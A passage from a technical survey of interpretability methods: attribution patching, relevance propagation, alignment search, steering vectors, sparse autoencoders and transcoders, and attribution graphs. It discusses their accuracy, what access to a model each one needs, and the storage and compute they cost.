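Ordinary gradients can count a contribution twice. If a block multiplies a = 3 by b = 2, the gradients are 2 for a and 3 for b. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 for both, a total of 12, although the output is 6. The relevance rule halves both shares. Other rules treat the factor in the final normalisation, or part of a neuron's activation function, as a constant. In code, each rule is a stop-gradient, which uses a value as normal in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass.

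The table shows each method's correlation with real patching over 100 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. The number before the slash is for attribution patching, and the number after it is for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
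| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

RelP agrees better with real patching in almost every case, often by a wide margin, but its agreement is weakest on the largest model tested. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with much less computation.

Relevance propagation's rules have to fit the architecture, so someone must choose them for each model family. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2017. The method can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, because the rules depend on how the code arranges the computation. Ordinary gradients are the same for both networks.

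### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error was between 7% and 69%. In GPT-2 small, a duplicate token head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching.

They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang conclude that local fixes such as AtP* leave out the main source of error, although they didn't test AtP* itself. They instead add the next term of the expansion:

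estimate = g · d + ½ dᵀ H d

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The server never has to build H. It computes g, then runs a second backward pass through g · d to get H d. This requires a backward pass that can itself be differentiated.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4% on the Mary-and-John task but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on factual recall. On Pythia-410M it overshot, and the error rose from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

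A user with write access seems to have little reason to use either version of this correction, because patching a head takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the simple correction and ten for the five-step version. The five-step version also requires a form of write access, because it sets the activation to intermediate values. The simple correction makes more sense for an interface that offers gradients but no writes.

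A few months later, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used real patching to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error and shifts the estimates for all the unpatched components by that amount. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, 256 real patches per layer used this way gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

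Errors also recur across prompts. A correction learned for each attention head on some factual prompts reduced the error in the head's estimated average effect on new factual prompts by 75% to 79%. The researchers project that learning these corrections becomes worthwhile within a few thousand prompts, so the method is best suited to long studies of a single task.

### Learning directions, vectors and prompts

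Unlike the methods above, which use gradients to estimate the effect of a known change, other methods use gradients to search for a change that has a desired effect. The search can take hundreds of steps, each with a forward and backward pass for every example. With 500 steps and 16 examples per step, it takes 8,000 forward passes and 8,000 backward passes.

Distributed alignment search looks for the part of an activation that stores a particular variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested it on a network that sees four objects and judges whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two. A simple algorithm would compare each pair and then compare the two answers. To find where the network stores the answer for the first pair:

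1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and store the activation h from each.
2. Patch a subspace of the base activation with the source's values: h(new) = h(base) + Rᵀ R (h(source) − h(base)). The k rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1.
3. Use the algorithm to predict the output if the first pair's answer came from the source input.
4. Compute how far the network's output is from this prediction, and use the gradient to adjust R. The network's own weights stay fixed.

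With k = 1, this is the patch along one direction described earlier. The measure of success is the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When Geiger and colleagues looked for both pairs' answers at once, the method reached 100%, while the best result from searching over groups of neurons was 60%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns the size of the subspace.

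High scores need careful interpretation, because the search optimises for them. Geiger and colleagues found that in randomly initialised networks with very large hidden layers, the search could raise its score even though the networks performed at chance on the task. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, the search found a subspace that had a perfect score and seemed to store the relation between two words. A second search split that subspace almost perfectly into representations of each word, so the model had probably stored the words rather than their relation.

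Learned steering vectors use the same kind of search. The user picks texts that show the desired behaviour and defines a loss L that falls as the model makes them more likely. If the server adds the vector v to the activation h(t) at every token t, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = Σ ∂L/∂h(t)

with the sum running over tokens and the gradients taken at the steered activations. The result can be much better than a vector made from averages. In the AxBench comparison, the vector trained with gradients scored more than twice as high as the difference of means.

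A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that take the place of token embeddings at the start of the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to these vectors to adjust them. The trained vectors usually don't match any real tokens, so a server has to accept embeddings as input both to train a soft prompt and to use one.

### What a gradient interface has to offer

| Method | Gradient with respect to | Other requirements |
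|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Activations | None |
| AtP* | Activations and attention weights | Gradients set to zero at a chosen layer |
| EAP-IG | Inputs of components | Blended embeddings as input |
| Second-order correction | Activations | A differentiable backward pass |
| RelP | Activations | Stop-gradients inside the model |
| Distributed alignment search | The user's matrix R | A patch in the same run |
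| Learned steering vector | The user's vector v | A write in the same run |
| Soft prompt | Input embeddings | Learned embeddings as input |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Added weights | None |

All of these methods depend on the choice of metric. If a server only offers the usual training loss (the negative log-probability of a chosen token), the user can still get the gradient of the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome", by requesting the gradient for each token and subtracting one from the other. But metrics based on an internal value, such as the score of a probe, require a server that supports custom metrics.

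The server also has to compute gradients under an intervention. For distributed alignment search, it must apply the patch, recompute the later layers and run the backward pass through the patched computation, because gradients from the unpatched run would be evaluated at different activations.

With read and write access, a user can differentiate through their own module, such as the matrix R, without the server running their code. The user computes h(new) locally, sends it to the server, receives ∂L/∂h(new), and applies the chain rule locally to get the gradient for R. This requires an exchange of activations at every training step. It also becomes awkward with modules at several layers, because a gradient at an early layer has to pass back through the modules at later ones.

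Full gradient vectors can reveal a model's weights. If M is one token's logit, the gradient at the output of the final normalisation is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. A user could therefore copy the small Llama model's entire matrix with about 128,000 requests, one per token. Gradients at the input embeddings also make it easier to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. For attribution patching, an owner can reduce the risk of revealing weights by computing the dot product on the server and returning one score per component.

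Software for open models already meets most of these requirements. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight to expose the gradients of every module. Users can also change how gradients flow and run training loops next to the model's weights. According to the comparison in *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), NNsight has no ready-made methods, whereas the captum library has more than 35 but lacks NNsight's general way to intervene on a model. Researchers using NNsight therefore have to write methods such as attribution patching themselves. Poupart's own library combines ready-made methods with general interventions.

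### Why production servers don't provide gradients

Memory is one obstacle. By a rough count, the intermediate values needed for a backward pass take up about 4 megabytes per token in the small Llama model at 16-bit precision, compared with about 0.13 megabytes for the stored keys and values. For one user's 2,000-token prompt, the intermediate values take up roughly 8 gigabytes. A server can save memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest, but that takes roughly as much computation as another forward pass.

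Inference engines also don't save the record of operations that a backward pass needs. Many of their fast GPU programs have no backward version, and the prerecorded sequences of GPU operations they replay contain no backward steps. A model owner who wants to offer gradients would probably run a second copy of the model in training software. Because of small numerical differences between the two copies, the gradients might not exactly match the model that serves customers.

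Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. If only the weights are quantised, gradients at activations still exist. For a layer that computes y = W x, the gradient at x is Wᵀ times the gradient at y, however coarsely W is stored. But the server can compute these gradients only if it has a backward version of the program that multiplies by the compressed weights.

Rounding the activations themselves makes the derivative zero almost everywhere. If a server rounds to the nearest 0.5, for example, 1.10 and 1.11 both become 1.0, even though a change from 1.1 to 1.6 raises the rounded value by 0.5. Training software usually ignores the rounding in the backward pass and treats the rounded value as if it were the input. This gives usable gradients, but they are the gradients of a smoothed version of the model.

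Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem with routing. Suppose a router scores expert A at 2.1 and expert B at 2.0, and sends the token to A. A patch that changes the scores to 2.0 and 2.2 would send it to B. Real patching captures this switch, but the gradient misses it because B never ran and the gradient reflects only what A does. The language models in the accuracy tests above have no experts, so those results may be too optimistic for mixture-of-experts models.

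### Fine-tuning APIs

Several AI companies already compute gradients for customers through fine-tuning APIs. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on them, often by adjusting a small adapter such as LoRA. These gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, and the customer normally receives a changed model, not the gradients.

Even a customer who could see the adapter's gradients would not learn what attribution patching needs. LoRA changes a layer's output from W x to W x + B A x, where A and B are small matrices. The gradient for B is

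∂L/∂B = Σ g(t) (A x(t))ᵀ

where g(t) is the gradient at the layer's output for token t. The sum runs over every token in the batch. With a LoRA of rank 16, the result has 16 columns, which is too few to recover 50 separate vectors g(t) from a 50-token prompt. The customer would also need to know the activations x(t). Optimisers then rescale the gradient before they apply it, so comparing the adapter before and after training would reveal even less.

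A fine-tuning API also doesn't let users patch an activation during training or block the gradient at one layer. Fine-tuning can still replace a learned steering vector when the goal is to control the model's behaviour. In the AxBench comparison, LoRA steered better than every steering vector. A researcher who wants to know which attention head moved the name "Mary" to the last token needs either gradients at activations or enough write access to patch the heads one at a time.

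## Exporting activations in bulk to train sparse dictionaries

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher only needs to run the language model forward and collect its activations, as for a probe. Training requires no gradients through the model and no write access to it. But a probe can learn from 2,000 activations and a tuned lens from about 66 million, while SAEs for large models have used billions.

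### What an SAE learns

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns f back into an estimate x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and there are usually many more features than x has entries. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Without the second term, an SAE this large could copy x perfectly using meaningless features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

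The function σ determines which features are active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU for its SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training penalizes the number of active features, but this number changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the thresholds need an approximate gradient. TopK SAEs need no such penalty because they keep only the k largest entries of f.

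### Why training takes so much text

An SAE with 16,384 features for the small Llama model has about 134 million weights, compared with 4,097 numbers in a linear probe. Many of its features are also rare. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens were independent, the chance that a sample of U tokens never activates it would be

(1 − p)^U

A feature that is active on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of a million tokens, and a 0.005% chance in a sample of ten million. Even if it is active once, one example is far too few to learn a direction and a threshold.

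Neighbouring tokens in a document on tax law have similar activations, and a training batch made up of them would push the SAE towards features for tax law. Researchers therefore shuffle activations from many texts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million and suspected that a perfect shuffle would add little, but they didn't check. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) saved all the activations first and then drew each batch at random from the whole collection, which mixed ordinary text, written reasoning and instruction-following examples. It trained each SAE on about 3.2 billion tokens.

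### The storage formula and Kimi K2 Thinking

The space that exported activations take up is

storage = tokens × width × bytes per number × hook points

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an export from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* (2025), the model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Goodfire's engineers exported the residual stream after one layer for 3 billion tokens. With two bytes per number, that comes to

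3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 × 1 ≈ 43 TB

Compression reduced this to about 33 TB. A node with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second during the export, so the job would have taken about 60 hours on one node or six hours on ten. A company or well-funded laboratory can afford the roughly 480 GPU-hours this requires. Storage is harder to reduce, because each activation takes up 14 kilobytes, thousands of times as much as its token.

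### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output m from its input h:

m̂ = D σ(W h + b) + c

The loss compares m̂ with m, so training takes two vectors per token, h and m. In models where an MLP block's output equals the residual reading after the block minus the one before it, a user can get both vectors from those two readings. A "skip" transcoder multiplies h by an extra matrix and adds the result to m̂, so that the features don't have to represent the linear part of what the block does.

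In a cross-layer transcoder, features at one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write the prediction for layer l′ as

m̂(l′) = Σ D(l→l′) f(l) + c(l′)

with the sum running over layers l up to and including l′. The prediction for layer 40 depends on features from 40 layers, so each training example has to include the inputs and outputs of every MLP block for the same token. For 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking at 16-bit precision, the requirements would be as follows.

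| Tool | Vectors per token | Storage before compression | Output of one node at 14,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at one layer | 1 | 43 TB | 0.2 GB/s |
| Transcoder at one layer | 2 | 86 TB | 0.4 GB/s |
| SAEs at all 61 layers | 61 | 2.6 PB | 12 GB/s |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 122 | 5.2 PB | 24 GB/s |

The last column assumes that the model keeps its speed, which is doubtful at 24 gigabytes per second.

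A cross-layer transcoder is very large because it has a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. With 65,536 features per layer, that works out to about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model has. A transcoder for a 61-layer model would need 1,891 decoder matrices instead of 136.

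### Gemma Scope and later collections

Most researchers use dictionaries that someone else has trained. Gemma Scope was the first very large public collection, with more than 400 SAEs in its main release. It covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and three layers of the largest. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP block's output and the residual stream in each layer of the smaller models. Reading the attention heads' outputs requires component-level access. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 22 petabytes of activations at 32-bit precision.

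Lieberum and colleagues estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than rerunning the model to regenerate them. Saved activations also let them retrain SAEs with different settings. The disks had to be fast because training a single SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model could require reading more than a gigabyte per second, so several training jobs shared each stream of data.

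Google DeepMind's announcement of the second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 PB of storage, five times as much as for the first. The collection has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

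Other projects have used much less data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, and Alibaba Cloud says the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders on a collection of 10 billion tokens with 32 H200 GPUs, but the loss had mostly levelled off after about 4,000 steps. A flat loss is weak evidence that the dictionary is complete, because rare features contribute little to the average error.

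### How a server captures activations

Goodfire's engineers built their activation export into SGLang, an open-source serving engine. They used only prefill, which is much faster per token than generation. This works even when the training data is the model's own answers, because the model can generate them first and then process the finished text again.

Like DMI-Lib, their software copies activations into reserved GPU memory and moves them to the host computer while the model keeps running. For each copy, it queues a small record of where the copy is and which texts it came from. A final thread uses these records to split the batch into individual texts and label each vector with its text and token position, then compresses the data and writes it to disk.

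The labels are necessary because serving engines combine tokens from many texts in one batch and split long texts into pieces. An SAE could train on unlabelled vectors, but nobody could look up the passages that activate a feature. A transcoder needs the labels even for training, to match each input with its output. Small errors in the labels matter. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) shifted one copy of a set of activations by a single token, and its correlation with the original fell to between 0.15 and 0.38.

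If the GPU produces activations faster than the server can move them, the server must either slow the model down or discard some activations. DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, lets users choose. Discarding requests does little harm to SAE training, as long as it doesn't remove one kind of text more often than others.

### Storing fewer activations, or smaller ones

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE can train on the same activations repeatedly. They fixed the total number of activations the SAE saw during training and varied how many were unique. As the number of unique activations grew, quality rose steeply and then levelled off. For an SAE with about 16,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, 20 million activations repeated 64 times explained almost as much variance as 1.28 billion fresh ones, and took 164 GB to store instead of 10.5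 TB. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million unique activations, an eightfold reduction.

They describe the diminishing value of repetition with a formula. If U activations each appear R extra times, they are worth

U · [1 + T (1 − e^(−R/T))]

fresh activations, where T is a constant fitted to the results. In the simpler of two fits T is 13.7, so the 20 million activations above are worth about 291 million fresh ones, and more repetition would add almost nothing. The other fit is more accurate and has T fall as the dictionary grows, which means that larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

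Storing 160 million activations from Kimi K2 Thinking would take 2.3 TB instead of 43 TB. However, the experiments only covered models with up to 8 billion parameters and used one training run per setting. The number of unique activations needed also depends on the text. An SAE trained on mathematical text needed twice as many as one trained on Python code.

Rounding activations to fewer bits also saves space. Draye and colleagues report that 8-bit rounding and file compression shrank their activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. By the storage formula, 16-bit inputs and outputs for their 300 million tokens would take 39 TB, so the 20 TB may include only the inputs or only the outputs.

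Yeung studied how rounding affects the features an SAE learns. He trained one SAE on the original activations and another on the rounded ones, and counted how many of the first SAE's features had a close match in the second. For comparison, he also retrained on the original activations with a different random seed. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Change | Features with a close match |
|---|---|
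| None | 100% |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits after standardising each entry | About 38% |
| New random seed | 23.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits with one scale per token | 15.6% |

A few entries in each activation are much larger than the rest, so a single scale per token leaves too few levels for the small ones. Standardising each entry (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) fixes this without making the files larger. Reconstruction error hardly reflects changes in storage format. Moving from 16-bit storage to a workable 4-bit format raised it only from 13.55% to 13.61% of the variance, but the share of matching features fell by more than a third.

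### Training without an export

An SAE can also train on activations as the model produces them. The server runs the model on some text, puts the activations in a buffer, trains the SAE on random batches from it, and replaces the old activations with new ones. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a buffer of a million activations takes about 14 GB. However, training another SAE later requires running the model again. Lieberum and colleagues consider this approach better when disk space is limited or when researchers know all their settings in advance. In the latter case, several SAEs can train on the same stream of activations.

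Training the dictionary on the model owner's servers suits closed models, because the activations never leave those servers. The user could upload text and choose a hook point, a dictionary size and a sparsity level, and the server would run the training, much as a fine-tuning API does. At four bytes per token, 3 billion tokens of text take up 12 GB, which is far easier to transfer than 43 TB of activations. The server could also find the passages needed to label the features. Draye and colleagues' software does this without storing activations, by keeping a running list of the passages that activate each feature most. To apply the finished SAE, the user would still need activations or a server that runs the encoder.

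Adapting an existing dictionary may require less training than starting from scratch. McDougall and colleagues initialized their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from the base models' SAEs, then trained them further on the chat models' responses. They report that this sped up training and made features easier to compare between the two versions. The owner of a closed model could use the same method after each update, but someone would still have to train the first dictionary.

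### Steps that need writes or gradients

Read access to activations is enough to measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs them, but not whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. The usual test replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ during the forward pass and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. This requires write access and logprobs, but not in bulk; Lieberum and colleagues used about 2 million tokens.

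Splicing SAE reconstructions into the model shows differences that reconstruction error misses. In Gemma 2, SAEs left roughly the same share of variance unexplained at all three places in a layer, but splicing in the residual stream's reconstruction degraded the model's performance more than splicing in either of the other two. All later layers read the residual stream, and a single block's output is only a small part of it.

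End-to-end training includes the effect on predictions in the loss. McDougall and colleagues used

loss = (E + αβK) / (1 + β)

where E is the reconstruction error and K is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the splice. β sets the weight of K, and α = E/K puts the two terms on the same scale. Training treats α as a constant. To reduce K, the server must splice in x̂, run the later layers and send a gradient back through them to the SAE, so it needs writes and gradients in the same run. McDougall and colleagues did this only for a few dictionaries, in a short phase after ordinary training. An interface with read access alone therefore supports most of the training, but neither this last phase nor the splicing test.

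### Do SAEs repay the cost?

The case against SAEs mostly comes from comparisons with methods that need less compute. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly for this reason, the team reduced its work on the fundamentals of SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 113 datasets. SAEs sometimes did better than other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that SAEs repeatedly showed promising results, but the advantage disappeared when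 they found a stronger baseline. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) outperformed older ones on another benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets.

It is also uncertain whether SAEs find the features a model really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values, and it still came close to a fully trained SAE on several measures. They also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Yeung's result for a change of random seed adds to the doubt, although the share of matching features rose from 23.0% to 42.3% with ten times as much training, so short training probably caused some of the instability.

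Peng, Movva and colleagues give the main reply in *Position*. They accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts a researcher already knows, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This is a fair objection to many of the comparisons, since a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. But it doesn't answer the comparison on finding spurious correlations, which is a kind of discovery that simple methods did equally well.

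*Qwen-Scope* makes a more practical case for SAEs, using them for steering, data classification and training. In one example, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the unwanted text. Steering with the difference between mean activations on Chinese and English text is an obvious alternative that takes less compute, so examples like this are only weak evidence for SAEs without that comparison.

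For a known concept, it makes sense to ask a model's owner for a few thousand activations and train a probe. A bulk export is easier to justify when researchers don't know what they are looking for, or when many of them will share the resulting dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 appeared nine months after Google DeepMind's negative results. Its technical paper, by McDougall and colleagues, focuses less on new SAE designs than on using dictionaries to debug strange behaviour and trace circuits. Transcoders are the main tool for tracing circuits, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of their features are "neurons in disguise", so an interface that exposes neurons might provide some of the same information without any training.

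## Tracing circuits with attribution graphs

A transcoder shows which features are active while a model reads a prompt, but not how those features lead to one another or to the model's answer. An attribution graph shows these connections for one prompt and one predicted token. Most of its nodes are transcoder features, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic used on its own models. This version requires bulk export, read access, gradients and write access, as well as control over attention.

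### Training the replacement model

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder on a large set of recorded MLP inputs and outputs from the model. Each of the transcoder's features can write to several layers. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, while its largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. For an outsider studying a closed model, the activations are probably harder to get than the computing time.

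Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token about half of the time. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easy tokens is probably higher. Errors compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

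### Freezing the rest of the model

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researcher corrects it separately for each prompt. In the second step, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records the active features and the error for each MLP block at each token, which is the real output minus the transcoder's prediction. This requires read access to the MLP inputs and outputs at all layers. With the largest Haiku transcoder, about 235 features were active per token and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

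The third step builds a local replacement model, which adds the errors back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This construction guarantees that its activations and output exactly match the original model's on this prompt. Each attention head now computes a fixed weighted sum of value vectors, and normalisation becomes division by a fixed number. Every path from one feature to the next is therefore linear, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

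The simplest way to hold the attention patterns fixed is to use eager attention. A server with a fused attention kernel that supports backward passes can also treat the patterns as fixed when computing gradients. It does this by blocking the gradient at the queries and keys, since the patterns depend only on them.

### Computing the edges

A graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

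A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d(s, l)ᵀ J(l→t) e(t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source feature, d(s, l) is its decoder vector for layer l, and e(t) is the target feature's encoder vector. J(l→t) contains the derivatives of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream at the source's token and layer l, with everything above frozen. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

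The server never has to build J. To find all the edges into one target, it does the following:

1. Take the target feature's input, e(t) · x, as the metric.
2. Run a backward pass from this metric, with stop-gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
3. Read the gradient at every earlier layer and token, take its dot product with each source's decoder vectors, and multiply by a(s).

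The metric is an internal value, so the server has to support custom metrics. The method also needs many more backward passes than attribution patching, because a graph has a metric for every active feature instead of just one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory. At 235 active features per token, a 32-token prompt would reach this limit.

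*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The table shows a much simplified graph for this prompt, with invented numbers and no bias terms.

| Edge | a(s) | w(s→t) | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
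| Error → Texas | – | – | 0.5 | 20% |
| Texas → say "Austin" | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Capital → say "Austin" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Dallas → say "Austin" | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Say "Austin" → logit of "Austin" | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 100% |

The weights into each feature add up to its strength. The Texas feature, for example, receives 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is the value of a(s) in its outgoing edge. Haiku's real graph has the same two routes from Dallas, one through Texas and one that bypasses it.

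### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The fifth step is to keep only the parts that matter most for the output, which takes no further access to the model. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and converts the edges into each node to shares, as in the last column of the table. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the logit and adds up the paths. Dallas has an influence of 0.2 through the shortcut and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through Texas, for a total of 0.6. The capital feature has an influence of 0.3 and the error node 0.1. If S is the matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

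S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

Two scores computed from the same numbers measure how much of the computation the graph explains. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. It is 0.9 here if the Dallas and capital features get all their input from their own tokens. The second score, completeness, gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs are mostly explained.

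By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default produced a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser threshold produced one with 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

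### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output by a different mechanism from the original. The sixth step therefore tests the graph by changing features in the original model, which requires write access. In the worked graph, setting the Texas feature to zero should reduce the "say Austin" feature from 4 to 2 and its contribution to the logit from 6 to 3. In practice, researchers often have to set features to a negative multiple of their original strength to change the output noticeably.

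In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They grouped and labelled the features before measuring any of these effects, which makes the result more convincing.

Some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed, however, because Anthropic's researchers hold attention patterns fixed during the test and clamp the MLP outputs over a range of layers. A feature's direct effect on the next one then follows from the same dot products that produced the edge. The meaningful test is whether the effect continues for two or more steps.

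Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over the following layers, so short chains in a graph have better support than long ones.

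### Results and gaps

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one success, a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were already active on the line break before the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. They chose their published cases from the successes and say even these graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

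Error nodes caused one kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused a garbled request for malware, because nearly all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where auditors are especially likely to need to explain a model's response to an unusual prompt.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an unknown one.

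A third gap comes from the frozen attention patterns. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. For a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, the graph shows that the model copied the letter, but not how it found the right answer.

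### Extending graphs through attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this third gap. A head's attention score is a product of two residual vectors, one at the query token and one at the key token. If SAEs split these vectors into features with strengths a and directions v, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

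score = Σ a(i) a(j) v(i)ᵀ W v(j) + terms for biases and errors

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the largest terms showed that some heads were looking for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the second kind of feature on the key side of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers.

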